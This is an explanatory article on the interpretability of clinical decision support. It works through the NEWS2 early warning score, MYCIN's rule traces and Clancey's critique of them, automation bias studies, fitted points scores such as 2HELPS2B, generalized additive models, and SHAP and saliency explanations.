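# Interpretability of Clinical Decision Support: Rule-Based Protocols, Learned Models and Automation Bias

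## What are rule-based and learned decision support?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or risk estimates about a particular patient. The first such programs date from the 1970s. They were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital systems and often remained academic projects, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). Much of today's software runs inside the electronic health record or the system doctors use to enter prescriptions. Some of it follows rules that experts wrote, and some uses models fitted to the records of past patients.

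Rule-based and learned systems can both produce a wrong recommendation. A developer or hospital may find the fault before or during use, or the clinician at the bedside may reject the recommendation. People often assume that finding faults and rejecting wrong recommendations are both easier if somebody can follow how the software reached its output. Whether they are right depends on which of several meanings of "follow" they have in mind.

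### Three everyday forms

Drug alerts are among the most widespread forms of rule-based decision support. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines and shows a warning if the pair is on a list of dangerous combinations. For example, taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, with the painkiller ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful combination. Similar rules check a drug against other facts in the record. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) gives the example of a rule that blocks metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient with impaired kidneys. Many systems let the doctor either withdraw the order or override the alert by dismissing it and prescribing anyway.

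To calculate a bedside score, a nurse measures the patient's pulse, breathing rate and a few other signs, uses a printed table to give each one points, and adds them up. The total determines who should come to see the patient and how soon. Hospitals used such scores on paper long before they had electronic records, and in many places the record system now calculates the total.

The third form is a predicted risk. The software takes values from the patient's record, sometimes hundreds of them, and returns a probability, such as the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Someone still has to decide which probability should trigger a warning. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* includes this decision, for example whether to show an amber light at 0.75, among the points where developers need clinicians' knowledge.

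### A worked example: the National Early Warning Score 2

Hospitals across Britain's National Health Service use one bedside score, the National Early Warning Score, for patients aged 16 or over who are not pregnant. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, launched it in 2012 and revised it in 2017. The scoring table and thresholds below come from the College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

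Take a patient with a mild fever who is breathing rather fast, without extra oxygen, and whose pulse is up.

| Measurement | Patient | Band in the table | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate (per minute) | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 95 | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
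| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

For a total of 5 or 6, the Royal College of Physicians asks for an urgent review by a clinician or team competent in acute illness. At 7 it asks for an emergency review by a team that includes staff with critical care skills. No single reading in this patient is extreme, since an extreme value scores 3 points and none of these scores more than 2. The reason for adding up the points is that, as the College points out, a patient can reach a total of 12, with a very high risk of a bad outcome, without one extreme value.

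Anyone with the table can redo this calculation and see what would change it. With a pulse of 110, the patient would score 6 and get the lower level of response. The total would also be 6 if the patient had a form of lung failure in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, because the College provides a second oxygen scale for those patients, on which 95% on air earns no points. A clinician has to choose the scale, and choosing the wrong one would make the total wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

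The completed table is a trace, the record of the inputs and steps that produced one recommendation. Traceability is the degree to which a person can follow and reproduce those steps, and here it is about as high as it can be. A justification is the medical reason why a step is correct. The table doesn't show why the second point for a fast pulse starts at 111, or why the emergency threshold is 7 and not 8. Any reasons are in the College's account of how its working group developed the score. The group reviewed the weights in older scores, looked at an analysis of hospital data and made adjustments based on clinical opinion. Traces without justifications were already a problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a rule-based system that gave advice on infections.

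### Who set the numbers, and who can read them

Writers often sort decision support into two classes. Sutton and colleagues, for example, separate knowledge-based systems, which run on if-then rules, from "non-knowledge-based" ones, which use machine learning or statistical pattern recognition, and they associate the black-box problem with the second class. This division merges the question of who set the parameters (thresholds, points and weights) with the question of whether a person can read the calculation.

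A rule-based protocol is a short set of if-then rules or points, written by experts, that leads from patient findings to a recommendation. A learned model has parameters that a computer has fitted to data. Either can be interpretable, which means that a person can read its full calculation, whether experts or a computer set its parameters. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict version of this test, in which a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

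| Form | Where the parameters come from | Can a person read the calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| If-then protocol | Experts | Yes, while the rules are few |
| Points score | Experts, often with data as a check | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Patient data | Yes, if the inputs are few and meaningful |
| Boosted trees | Patient data | One tree at a time, but not the sum of hundreds |
| Image network | Labelled patient images | No |
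| Language model | Mostly general text, sometimes patient records | No |

Logistic regression is the clearest case of a learned model that people can read. It computes the logarithm of the odds of an outcome as a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a patient finding and each b is a weight the computer has fitted. In an invented example, b₀ is −4, a pulse above 110 adds 0.7 to the log-odds and more than 20 breaths a minute adds 0.9. A patient with both findings has log-odds of −2.4, or a probability of about 8%. A reader can check this with a calculator and see that the fast pulse about doubled the odds, since e^0.7 is close to 2.

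This is nearly the same arithmetic as the early warning score. Researchers disagree somewhat about how readable logistic regression is. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025), a paper on neural networks that yield logical rules, ranks it below decision trees because a person can follow a tree's conditions from input to decision. The difference seems small for a model with a handful of inputs. Reading the weights also does not show whether they are justified. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

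Expert judgment and data are also less separate than the table suggests. Members of the College's group tested the original score on almost 200,000 sets of observations from about 35,000 hospital admissions before its launch. Until 2017, a single extreme value counted as the same level of alert as a total of 5. The College downgraded that alert because an analysis of a large patient dataset had found that escalating care on single extreme values would raise the workload by 40% and the detection of bad outcomes by only 3%. Learned models also depend on human judgment, since people choose which inputs a model gets, how to treat missing values and what counts as the outcome.

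Models further down the table quickly become harder to read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value. Boosting fits many small trees one after another, each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. Each tree is a set of rules, but no single tree gives the prediction. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* makes a similar observation about random forests, which combine many trees by a weighted vote. An image network passes the brightness of each pixel through layers of multiplication and addition with millions of weights, and a typical weight does not correspond to anything a radiologist would name. A language model does the same with pieces of text, usually with billions of weights. It can print reasons in good English, but these are further output and do not record the calculation.

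Expert-written rules can also become unreadable when there are too many of them. A checker that covers 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs, and even if only a small fraction are dangerous, no pharmacist can survey the whole list. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

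Even in a large rule base, an alert usually comes from one rule or a few, so its trace stays short however long the list is. Lipton makes the corresponding point about decision trees, where the number of branches may grow much faster than the path a single case takes through them. A doctor with one patient needs only that trace or path, but someone looking for faults across the whole system, such as two rules that contradict each other, needs to read far more.

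Developers offer post hoc explanations for models that nobody can read. A separate method produces these explanations after the model has given its output. The method may colour the parts of an X-ray that seem to have influenced the result, or list the inputs with the largest apparent effect. An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the output. A post hoc explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. Lipton observes that the reasons people give for their own decisions are also post hoc, since they are unlikely to describe how the brain reached those decisions.

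### Measures of accuracy

Studies of both kinds of system often report four measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

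Clinicians experience a tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, and this depends heavily on how common the condition is. The College cites a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 77% for an early warning score of 3 or more as a screen for severe sepsis. If 100 of 1,000 arriving patients have the condition, a tool with those figures flags 93 of them and 207 of the other 900, so 31% of its alerts are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have it, about 4% of the same tool's alerts are correct. Clinicians who see mostly false alerts tend to start dismissing all of them, including important ones, which Sutton and colleagues describe as alert fatigue.

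### Automation bias

Users over-rely on decision support when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Much of the research on over-reliance concerns automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information or one's own checking. This bias leads to commission errors, in which users act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it.

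Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) demonstrated both omission and commission errors in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system and nine patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios, the researchers deliberately made the software miss the unsafe drug and show a false alert for a safe one. A student who prescribed the unsafe drug made an omission error. A student who withheld the safe drug because of the false alert made a commission error, even though the mistake was not prescribing something.

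Language models can lead to the same errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on their use in infectious disease consultation, describes potential commission errors such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection.

The students could open a standard drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Researchers can measure how often students and practising clinicians make errors under these conditions, but why they make them is less settled. Lyell and colleagues cite some studies that tie commission errors to people looking up less of the information that would reveal the bad advice, and others in which people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice. If the second pattern is common, showing clinicians a readable trace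 will not be enough to make them reject a wrong recommendation.

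## What does the trace of a rule-based recommendation show?

The early warning score reaches its recommendation by adding seven numbers. Other rule-based systems take several steps, using the conclusion of one rule as a condition of the next. MYCIN, which a Stanford research group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, could print these steps on request. Members of the group later studied the printouts and described in detail what was missing.

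A doctor answered MYCIN's questions at a keyboard, and the program listed the organisms most likely to be causing the infection and recommended drugs against them. It had 200 rules in 1975, when Shortliffe, one of its designers, described it in *Details of the Consultation System*, and almost 500 by 1978. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN group's book, studies had found the program's decisions excellent, but the group never ran its planned test on hospital wards and retired the infection rules in 1978. The evidence about MYCIN's explanations therefore comes from printed consultations and the builders' own analysis, and does not cover effects on patients.

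### Backward chaining and the WHY command

Each MYCIN rule had one or more conditions and a conclusion. Most conclusions carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the conditions supported them. A program can run such rules forwards, from the known data to whatever follows. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contrasts this with MYCIN's main method, backward chaining, which starts from a goal. In outline, it worked like this:

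1. The program took a goal, such as finding the organism behind a patient's meningitis.
2. It looked up every rule with a conclusion about that goal.
3. It checked each rule's conditions in order. An unknown condition became a new goal, and the program went back to step 2 for it.
4. If no rule could settle a goal, the program put a question to the doctor.
5. If all of a rule's conditions held, the program recorded the conclusion and its certainty. If one failed, it dropped the rule.

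Several rules could contribute to the same conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the doctor gave the bacterium *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74.

The program asked questions only while working on a rule, so it could always display that rule as the reason for a question. Shortliffe first used this for debugging, adding a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how the group realised that an English version would also give a doctor a partial justification for the question. Randall Davis, another member of the group, renamed the command WHY and made the program keep a record of its goals and rules. A doctor could type WHY several times to trace the reasoning from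 the current question up to the main goal. Another command, HOW, displayed the rules or answers that had established a particular fact. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable system. A survey of preferences cannot show whether explanations improve doctors' decisions.

### The steroids rule in a printed consultation

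Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, follows one rule through a consultation about a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Rule 543 has four conditions:

- the infection is meningitis;
- there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, with no direct laboratory observation;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

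If all four hold, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The program had established the first three conditions and still needed information about steroids. It addressed this indirectly in question 23, which asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times before answering.

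| Command | Goal on the screen | Rule on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | Is the patient immunosuppressed? | Rule 343: if not a compromised host, then definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed |
| WHY again | Has the patient received corticosteroids? | Rule 395: if not immunosuppressed, then definitely (1.0) no corticosteroids |
| WHY again | Which organisms are causing the infection? | Rule 543: if receiving corticosteroids, then evidence for the three bacteria |

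The user then answered no. The program used Rule 343 to conclude that the patient was not immunosuppressed, and then Rule 395 to conclude that the patient had not received steroids, so Rule 543 failed on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the user asked whether the program had considered steroids. The program printed that the condition was already false and, in reply to two more questions, listed Rule 395 and question 23 as the source.

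A reader can find a weak point in this trace. MYCIN used the answer to a much broader question to conclude with full certainty that the patient had not received steroids. If a doctor forgot about a course of steroids when answering question 23, the program would discard this evidence for three bacteria, and the doctor might never see the word "steroids" without typing WHY. The trace is also a faithful explanation, because the program printed the rules it was executing, whereas post hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

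### What the trace left out

Nothing in the printout connects steroids with *E. coli*. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, found similar gaps while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse the WHY facility and was surprised by how little it could help students.

Clancey's main example is a rule with a single condition: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule mentions neither effect, so a trace that prints it in full still omits its justification. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. He also gives the age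 limit there as 7 instead of 8, and a reader with only the rule could not tell which number was right.

The rule writers could reasonably leave out the steps linking the drug to stained teeth. These steps are the same for every child, so the program can reach the right answer without them. Many experts cannot readily state such steps either. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

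It is also unclear how detailed an explanation should be. Explaining how tetracycline binds to bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that most people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, and nobody needs to hear why black teeth are undesirable. But a satisfying explanation may be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember the rule.

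MYCIN's rules also did not show whether they rested on a definition, a cause, a correlation or chance. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives an example of each: *E. coli* are gram-negative rods by definition, streptomycin can cause deafness, outbreaks of one form of meningitis are correlated with crowded housing, and, by chance, proportionally more left-handed than right-handed people at a hospital had caught *E. coli*. All four would look alike when written as if-then rules, but a doctor has very different grounds for doubting each one.

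The certainty factors had a similar problem. In rules about causes, they generally combined the strength of the association with a judgment of how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who sees 0.4 next to *E. coli* can't tell how much of the number reflects probability and how much reflects the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated.

### Strategy, structure and support

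Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. For the steroids rule they look like this:

| Kind of knowledge | What it supplies | In the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The reason why the conclusion follows | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |
| Structure | The grouping of findings and diagnoses | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and the three bacteria are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis |
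| Strategy | A plan for what to consider and when | Look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses |

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules put some of this knowledge into the order of the conditions. Rule 535, about alcoholism and meningitis, checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The order would make no difference in logic, but it mattered in MYCIN because a false condition early in a rule kept the program from asking about the later ones. A doctor treating a child would therefore get no question about drinking. The rule assumes, without stating it, that children are not alcoholics. Rules 535 and 543 also share their first three conditions, which made the program establish that the infection was meningitis, and then that it was bacterial, before moving on to particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to work through a diagnosis, but MYCIN could not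 explain why it followed that order.

The order of whole rules was harder to interpret. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when somebody had entered each rule. It would therefore try Rule 535, on alcoholism, before Rule 543, on steroids, for no medical reason. Elsewhere the order did have a medical reason. For a pelvic abscess, a "meta-rule" (a rule about the use of other rules) put the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, ahead of those that mention gram-positive rods. The gut bacteria are the more likely cause of pelvic infections, and common causes should come first, but the meta-rule includes neither of these reasons. Someone following the questions on the screen could not tell whether their order came from the rule numbers or from a clinical judgment.

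### Two meanings of "shallow"

People who call rule-based systems shallow may mean that only a few steps separate the findings from the advice, or that the rules record associations without the mechanism behind them. *Major Lessons from This Work* discusses the word in connection with missing causal knowledge, and accepts it as a largely but not entirely true description of MYCIN. The early warning score is shallow in both senses because it has few steps and no mechanism. MYCIN could be shallow in only the second sense, linking many rules in a chain without giving a mechanism at any point.

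Adding the mechanism usually makes the trace longer. One MYCIN rule goes directly from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria. Clancey expanded it as follows:

low white cell count → leukopenia (a shortage of white cells) → immunosuppression → compromised host → infection by organisms already in the body → gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*

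The longer version has six steps instead of one. A doctor in a hurry can check the single step faster, but only the six steps show where the reasoning might fail for a particular patient.

A protocol with few steps has few places where a patient's circumstances can change the result. The tetracycline rule depends only on age. If a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and no other suitable drug is available, tetracycline won't kill the child, but the infection might, as Clancey points out. A doctor who knows the rule is there to protect teeth can see that this is a case for breaking it, while a doctor who knows only the rule has to obey it or guess. An exception for dangerous infections could have prevented the problem, but it would have made the rule longer.

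Extra conditions only help with cases that an author has foreseen. Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis from the fungus *Coccidioides* in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally came into contact with the fungus by travelling to California's San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there. According to newspapers, freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A rule that required a recent trip to the Valley would have missed these cases, and an author would be unlikely to add a condition about the wind. A doctor who understood how people get the disease could still make sense of the cases, because only the route of contact had changed.

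These examples give good reason to think that justifications help clinicians decide when to override a rule, but they don't show how often clinicians who know the reason override correctly. A clinician with a false reason, like the one about bacteria and glucose, could confidently break a sound rule. Clancey did not think causal reasoning could replace the rules. Doctors can't directly confirm many of the steps in a disease process, and a student who always worked from the underlying model would solve ordinary problems slowly.

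### What readers can do with a short protocol

Even when a protocol doesn't justify its rules, readers can repeat the whole calculation by hand, as with the early warning score, and a second clinician with the same findings should get the same result. If the result looks wrong, they can find the rule or finding they disagree with. In one of the consultations that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the user typed HOW to ask where two facts about a bacterium came from. Its need for oxygen came from Rule 027, with a certainty of 0.8, and its gram stain came from the user's own answer to question 11. A doctor who doubted the conclusion could dispute the rule with the people who wrote it or recheck the slide with the laboratory.

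MYCIN's builders had this use in mind. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* credits the idea to a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at MIT. He argued that a program had to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert could correct them.

Protocol writers can also record the justification somewhere else, as the Royal College of Physicians did for the early warning score. A hospital protocol can cite the guideline it came from, and MYCIN's rules had slots for the author's name, a written justification and references to the literature. A citation doesn't put the reason in front of a busy clinician, but anyone who doubts the recommendation can follow it to the source, and a committee can update it.

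A sentence of text could fill some of the gaps. For example, MYCIN recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug for serious *Pseudomonas* infections but did not explain that the two work better together. Wallis and Shortliffe use this example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* to introduce a prototype that stored causal links and short written justifications alongside its rules. Users rated their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program adjusted the amount of detail to the rating. The prototype addressed both long traces and missing reasons, but Wallis and Shortliffe demonstrate it on sample questions and do not test it on clinicians.

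Clancey's criticism also partly supports the case for readable rules. He could list what the rules left out because he could read them and question the people who had written them. In a postscript, he credits the rules' explicit form with making it possible to examine and improve them.

### Transparency and the people who use the system

Looking back at this work in 1993, Clancey changed his mind about what a justification is. He had treated it as an objective record of why a rule is correct, which experts could pass to users through the program. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what had gone wrong when people used the previous version of a rule. People can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so nobody can write down a full and final justification.

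Drawing on work by Etienne Wenger, Clancey also described transparency as "a relation between the design and the practices of a community", and rejected the idea that a system can be a "glass box" in itself. On this view, students needed to know, among other things, who had drawn up a classification of diseases, where experts disagreed about it and when it was misleading. If he had started again, he would have given medical students the original MYCIN and challenged them to find clinical cases where it failed and explain why.

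The early warning score's second oxygen scale is an example. Nurses on a lung ward may know from experience which patients need it and why, while a temporary nurse elsewhere may see only two similar columns in a table. Both see the same trace, but only the experienced nurse is likely to notice that somebody has used the wrong column. Clancey's essay reflects on his own project and reports no experiment. But if he is right, a developer would have to watch people work with a protocol, as well as inspect it, to establish that it is transparent.

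### From ten rules to hundreds

A clinician can read a ten-rule protocol in full and check how each rule affects the others. With several hundred rules, a short trace omits most of these effects. In one consultation, a user asked MYCIN how it had used a bacterium's need for oxygen. The program listed three rules that had used this fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had not succeeded. A doctor would have had to consider all 17 to work out what would have happened if the laboratory had reported the fact differently.

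MYCIN could display these rules on request, but it did not combine them into an overview. Wallis and Shortliffe note that a user who wanted to understand the reasoning as a whole had to ask for every rule the program had used. Users could get several rules in one explanation by adding a number to the WHY command, but they seldom did.

Rules that could each look reasonable when read alone sometimes caused problems together. Scott and colleagues show a case in which MYCIN had to identify an organism and followed four rules that led from one unknown to the next and finally back to the organism's identity. The program detected the loop, left out the last rule and could print all of it for the user.

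The meanings of terms also shifted as the rule base grew. MYCIN's rule writers used the term "significance" for an organism, and over time it came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program still gave correct answers, but the rules became harder to understand and change. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reports that people other than the original rule writers found the rules difficult to modify. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with those writers to untangle the rules' purposes. A hospital that has lost touch with the people who wrote its protocols could not do this, which could make it harder to find malfunctions in rules already in use.

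Software can do some of the work of reading rules. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that detected common errors in the rules of ONCOCIN, an adviser on cancer treatment, while developers were still adding to them. The program could do this because the rules followed a fixed format. A checker like this might find that no rule covers seven-year-olds, or that two rules about them conflict, but it could not determine whether the age limit for tetracycline should be 7 or 8.

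## How far can a learned model's reasoning be traced?

The form of a learned model mainly determines how much of its reasoning a person can trace. A person can trace a fitted points score as completely as the early warning score, but can trace almost none of a language model's reasoning, no matter how much text the model produces.

### Points scores fitted to data

Many bedside scores start as a logistic regression whose weights the developer rounds to whole numbers so that people can add them up. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows on six datasets that rounding can make a score much worse. On one dataset, about telephone marketing, rounding turned every weight into zero and gave everybody the same score. On another, with 961 mammograms, a score made by enlarging the weights and then rounding them gave cancer risks that were off by 16.2 percentage points on average.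 A score with whole numbers chosen directly from the data was off by 5.0 points, although the two had almost the same AUROC (0.846 and 0.843). A score can therefore rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities.

Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, considers only whole numbers from the start. The score s is a constant plus the points for the patient's findings, and the risk is p = 1 / (1 + e^−s). The computer looks for the points that minimise

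(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of findings with points)

Here n is the number of patients, and yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and −1 if not. The first term grows when the score gives a high risk to patients who did not have the outcome or a low risk to patients who did. The second adds a small penalty for every finding on the card. Developers can add conditions, for example that a history of seizures must never lower the risk. The program also calculates how far its answer could be from the best possible one. If the program proves that a score is optimal but the score still performs badly, the developer knows that the conditions were too strict.

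Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for seizure risk in intensive care. These patients can have seizures with no visible signs, so doctors detect them with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. RiskSLIM used 5,427 recordings and 87 candidate inputs to produce a scorecard of six findings, called 2HELPS2B.

| Finding | Points |
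|---|---|
| Any rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| One of three named patterns, such as periodic discharges on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The published risks follow the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(3−total)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with an earlier seizure, periodic discharges on one side and fast activity on top of them has 3 points and a predicted risk of 50%. Without the earlier seizure, the risk would be 27%.

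*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) compared these predictions with what happened to 2,111 other patients at six centres.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | <5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| Patients with a seizure (%) | 4 | 15 | 34 | 55 | 75 | 93 |

The overall calibration error for 2HELPS2B was 4.0%, under the team's preset limit of 5%, though the confidence interval reached 6.2%. Seizures were somewhat more common than predicted at total scores of 1 or more. Researchers can compare predicted and observed rates for any model that outputs probabilities, however opaque. With 2HELPS2B, they can also ask which of the six findings on the card deserves more points.

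The card has the same gaps as MYCIN's rules. It doesn't explain why brief rhythmic discharges are worth 2 points. In Struck and colleagues' data, isolated spikes went with 2.4 times the odds of a seizure and the three named patterns with 5.4 times, yet both are worth 1 point. Those ratios consider each finding alone. The difference may shrink when the findings are combined, but a reader can't tell from the card. All six findings raise the risk, as a neurologist would expect, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the developers required the points to agree with medical knowledge. The trace also shows zero both for an absent finding and for one that nobody recorded. Struck and colleagues likewise counted every undocumented finding as absent.

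A reader can't tell from the card that a computer chose the points. Ustun and Rudin print it alongside CHADS₂, a stroke score with a similar table of risks. A panel of experts set the points for CHADS₂, which assigns 1 or 2 points to each of five findings.

### Generalized additive models

A points score usually treats a finding as present or absent. A generalized additive model can use the full range of a measurement, because it replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve:

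log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that software fits to the data for one input. A person can read off the curve's height at the patient's value, which is the amount that input adds to the log-odds. In an invented model for death in intensive care, b₀ is −3. The temperature curve is U-shaped, with values of 0.9 at 34.5 °C, near 0 around 37 °C and 0.4 at 39.5 °C. The age curve is 1.1 at age 80. An 80-year-old with a temperature of 34.5 °C therefore has log-odds of −1.0, or a risk of about 27%. At a normal temperature, the same patient would have a risk of about 13%. A logistic regression with a single weight for temperature could not represent the U shape, because one weight can make the risk only rise or only fall with temperature.

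The sum assumes that a low temperature adds the same amount to the log-odds at every age. If that is wrong, the developer can add a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader looks up in a coloured grid instead of on a curve. A reader can manage a few dozen curves and grids, but with hundreds they face the same problem as someone trying to survey MYCIN's whole rule base.

Every curve is an exact part of the calculation, so the explanation is faithful, but its medical meaning is less certain. The records come from patients under treatment, so a dip in a curve may reflect better treatment, as in the well-known model that assigned pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. It may also reflect a shortage of patients in that range or a habit of data entry. Curves are also hard to interpret when inputs carry nearly the same information. If a model includes two blood tests of kidney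 function, the software can divide their effect between the two curves in many ways and make almost the same predictions each time, so a flat curve for one test doesn't show that the test or kidney function is unimportant.

### Shapley values

Boosted trees and neural networks have no separate curve for each input. The most common substitute in medicine is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It divides one patient's prediction among the inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The share of input i is

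φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. φᵢ is therefore the average change in the prediction when input i becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known.

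Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient about whom nothing is known. High lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, raises the predicted risk to 20% on its own. Low blood pressure alone raises it to 30%, and both together raise it to 60%. Either finding can become known first.

| Order | Change from lactate | Change from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 → 20: 10 points | 20 → 60: 40 points |
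| Blood pressure first | 30 → 60: 30 points | 10 → 30: 20 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The values add up correctly (10 + 20 + 30 = 60). But if the two effects were independent, lactate would add 10 points and blood pressure 20 to the baseline of 10%, for a risk of only 40%. The other 20 points arise only when both findings are present. SHAP assigns half of them to each finding, so the display doesn't show the interaction.

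This matters when a doctor asks what would change the prediction. Another model might give 30% for high lactate alone, 40% for low blood pressure alone and 60% for both. The two inputs don't interact in this model, yet its SHAP values are also 20 and 30. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, the predicted risk would be 20% in the original model and 30% in the other, but the doctor would see the same two bars for both models. Software can calculate interactions separately, but a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs of inputs.

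Calculating v(S) is also a practical problem because most models can't run with inputs missing. The software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The SHAP values therefore depend on which patients the software uses, and some of the filled-in combinations may be impossible in a real person. The number of sets doubles with every extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so programs often estimate the SHAP values from a sample of the sets.

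SHAP values describe the model, not the disease. A value of 30 points for low blood pressure doesn't mean that raising the pressure would lower the patient's risk by 30 points, or that low pressure causes the deaths. If a hospital measures lactate mainly in patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, the model may be picking up the doctor's suspicion, even though the chart labels the bar "lactate". Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, make a related criticism of SHAP and of LIME, which fits a small linear model around one patient's prediction. Both methods highlight the most influential inputs but don't reveal what association the model has learned, so people may credit it with human-like reasoning when it relies on a shortcut.

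### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the pixels that matter most to an image network's output, because a list of them would be hard for a radiologist to interpret. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how fast the output would change as that pixel got slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, combines the patterns that the network detects in one of its last layers to produce a smoother, coarser heat map.

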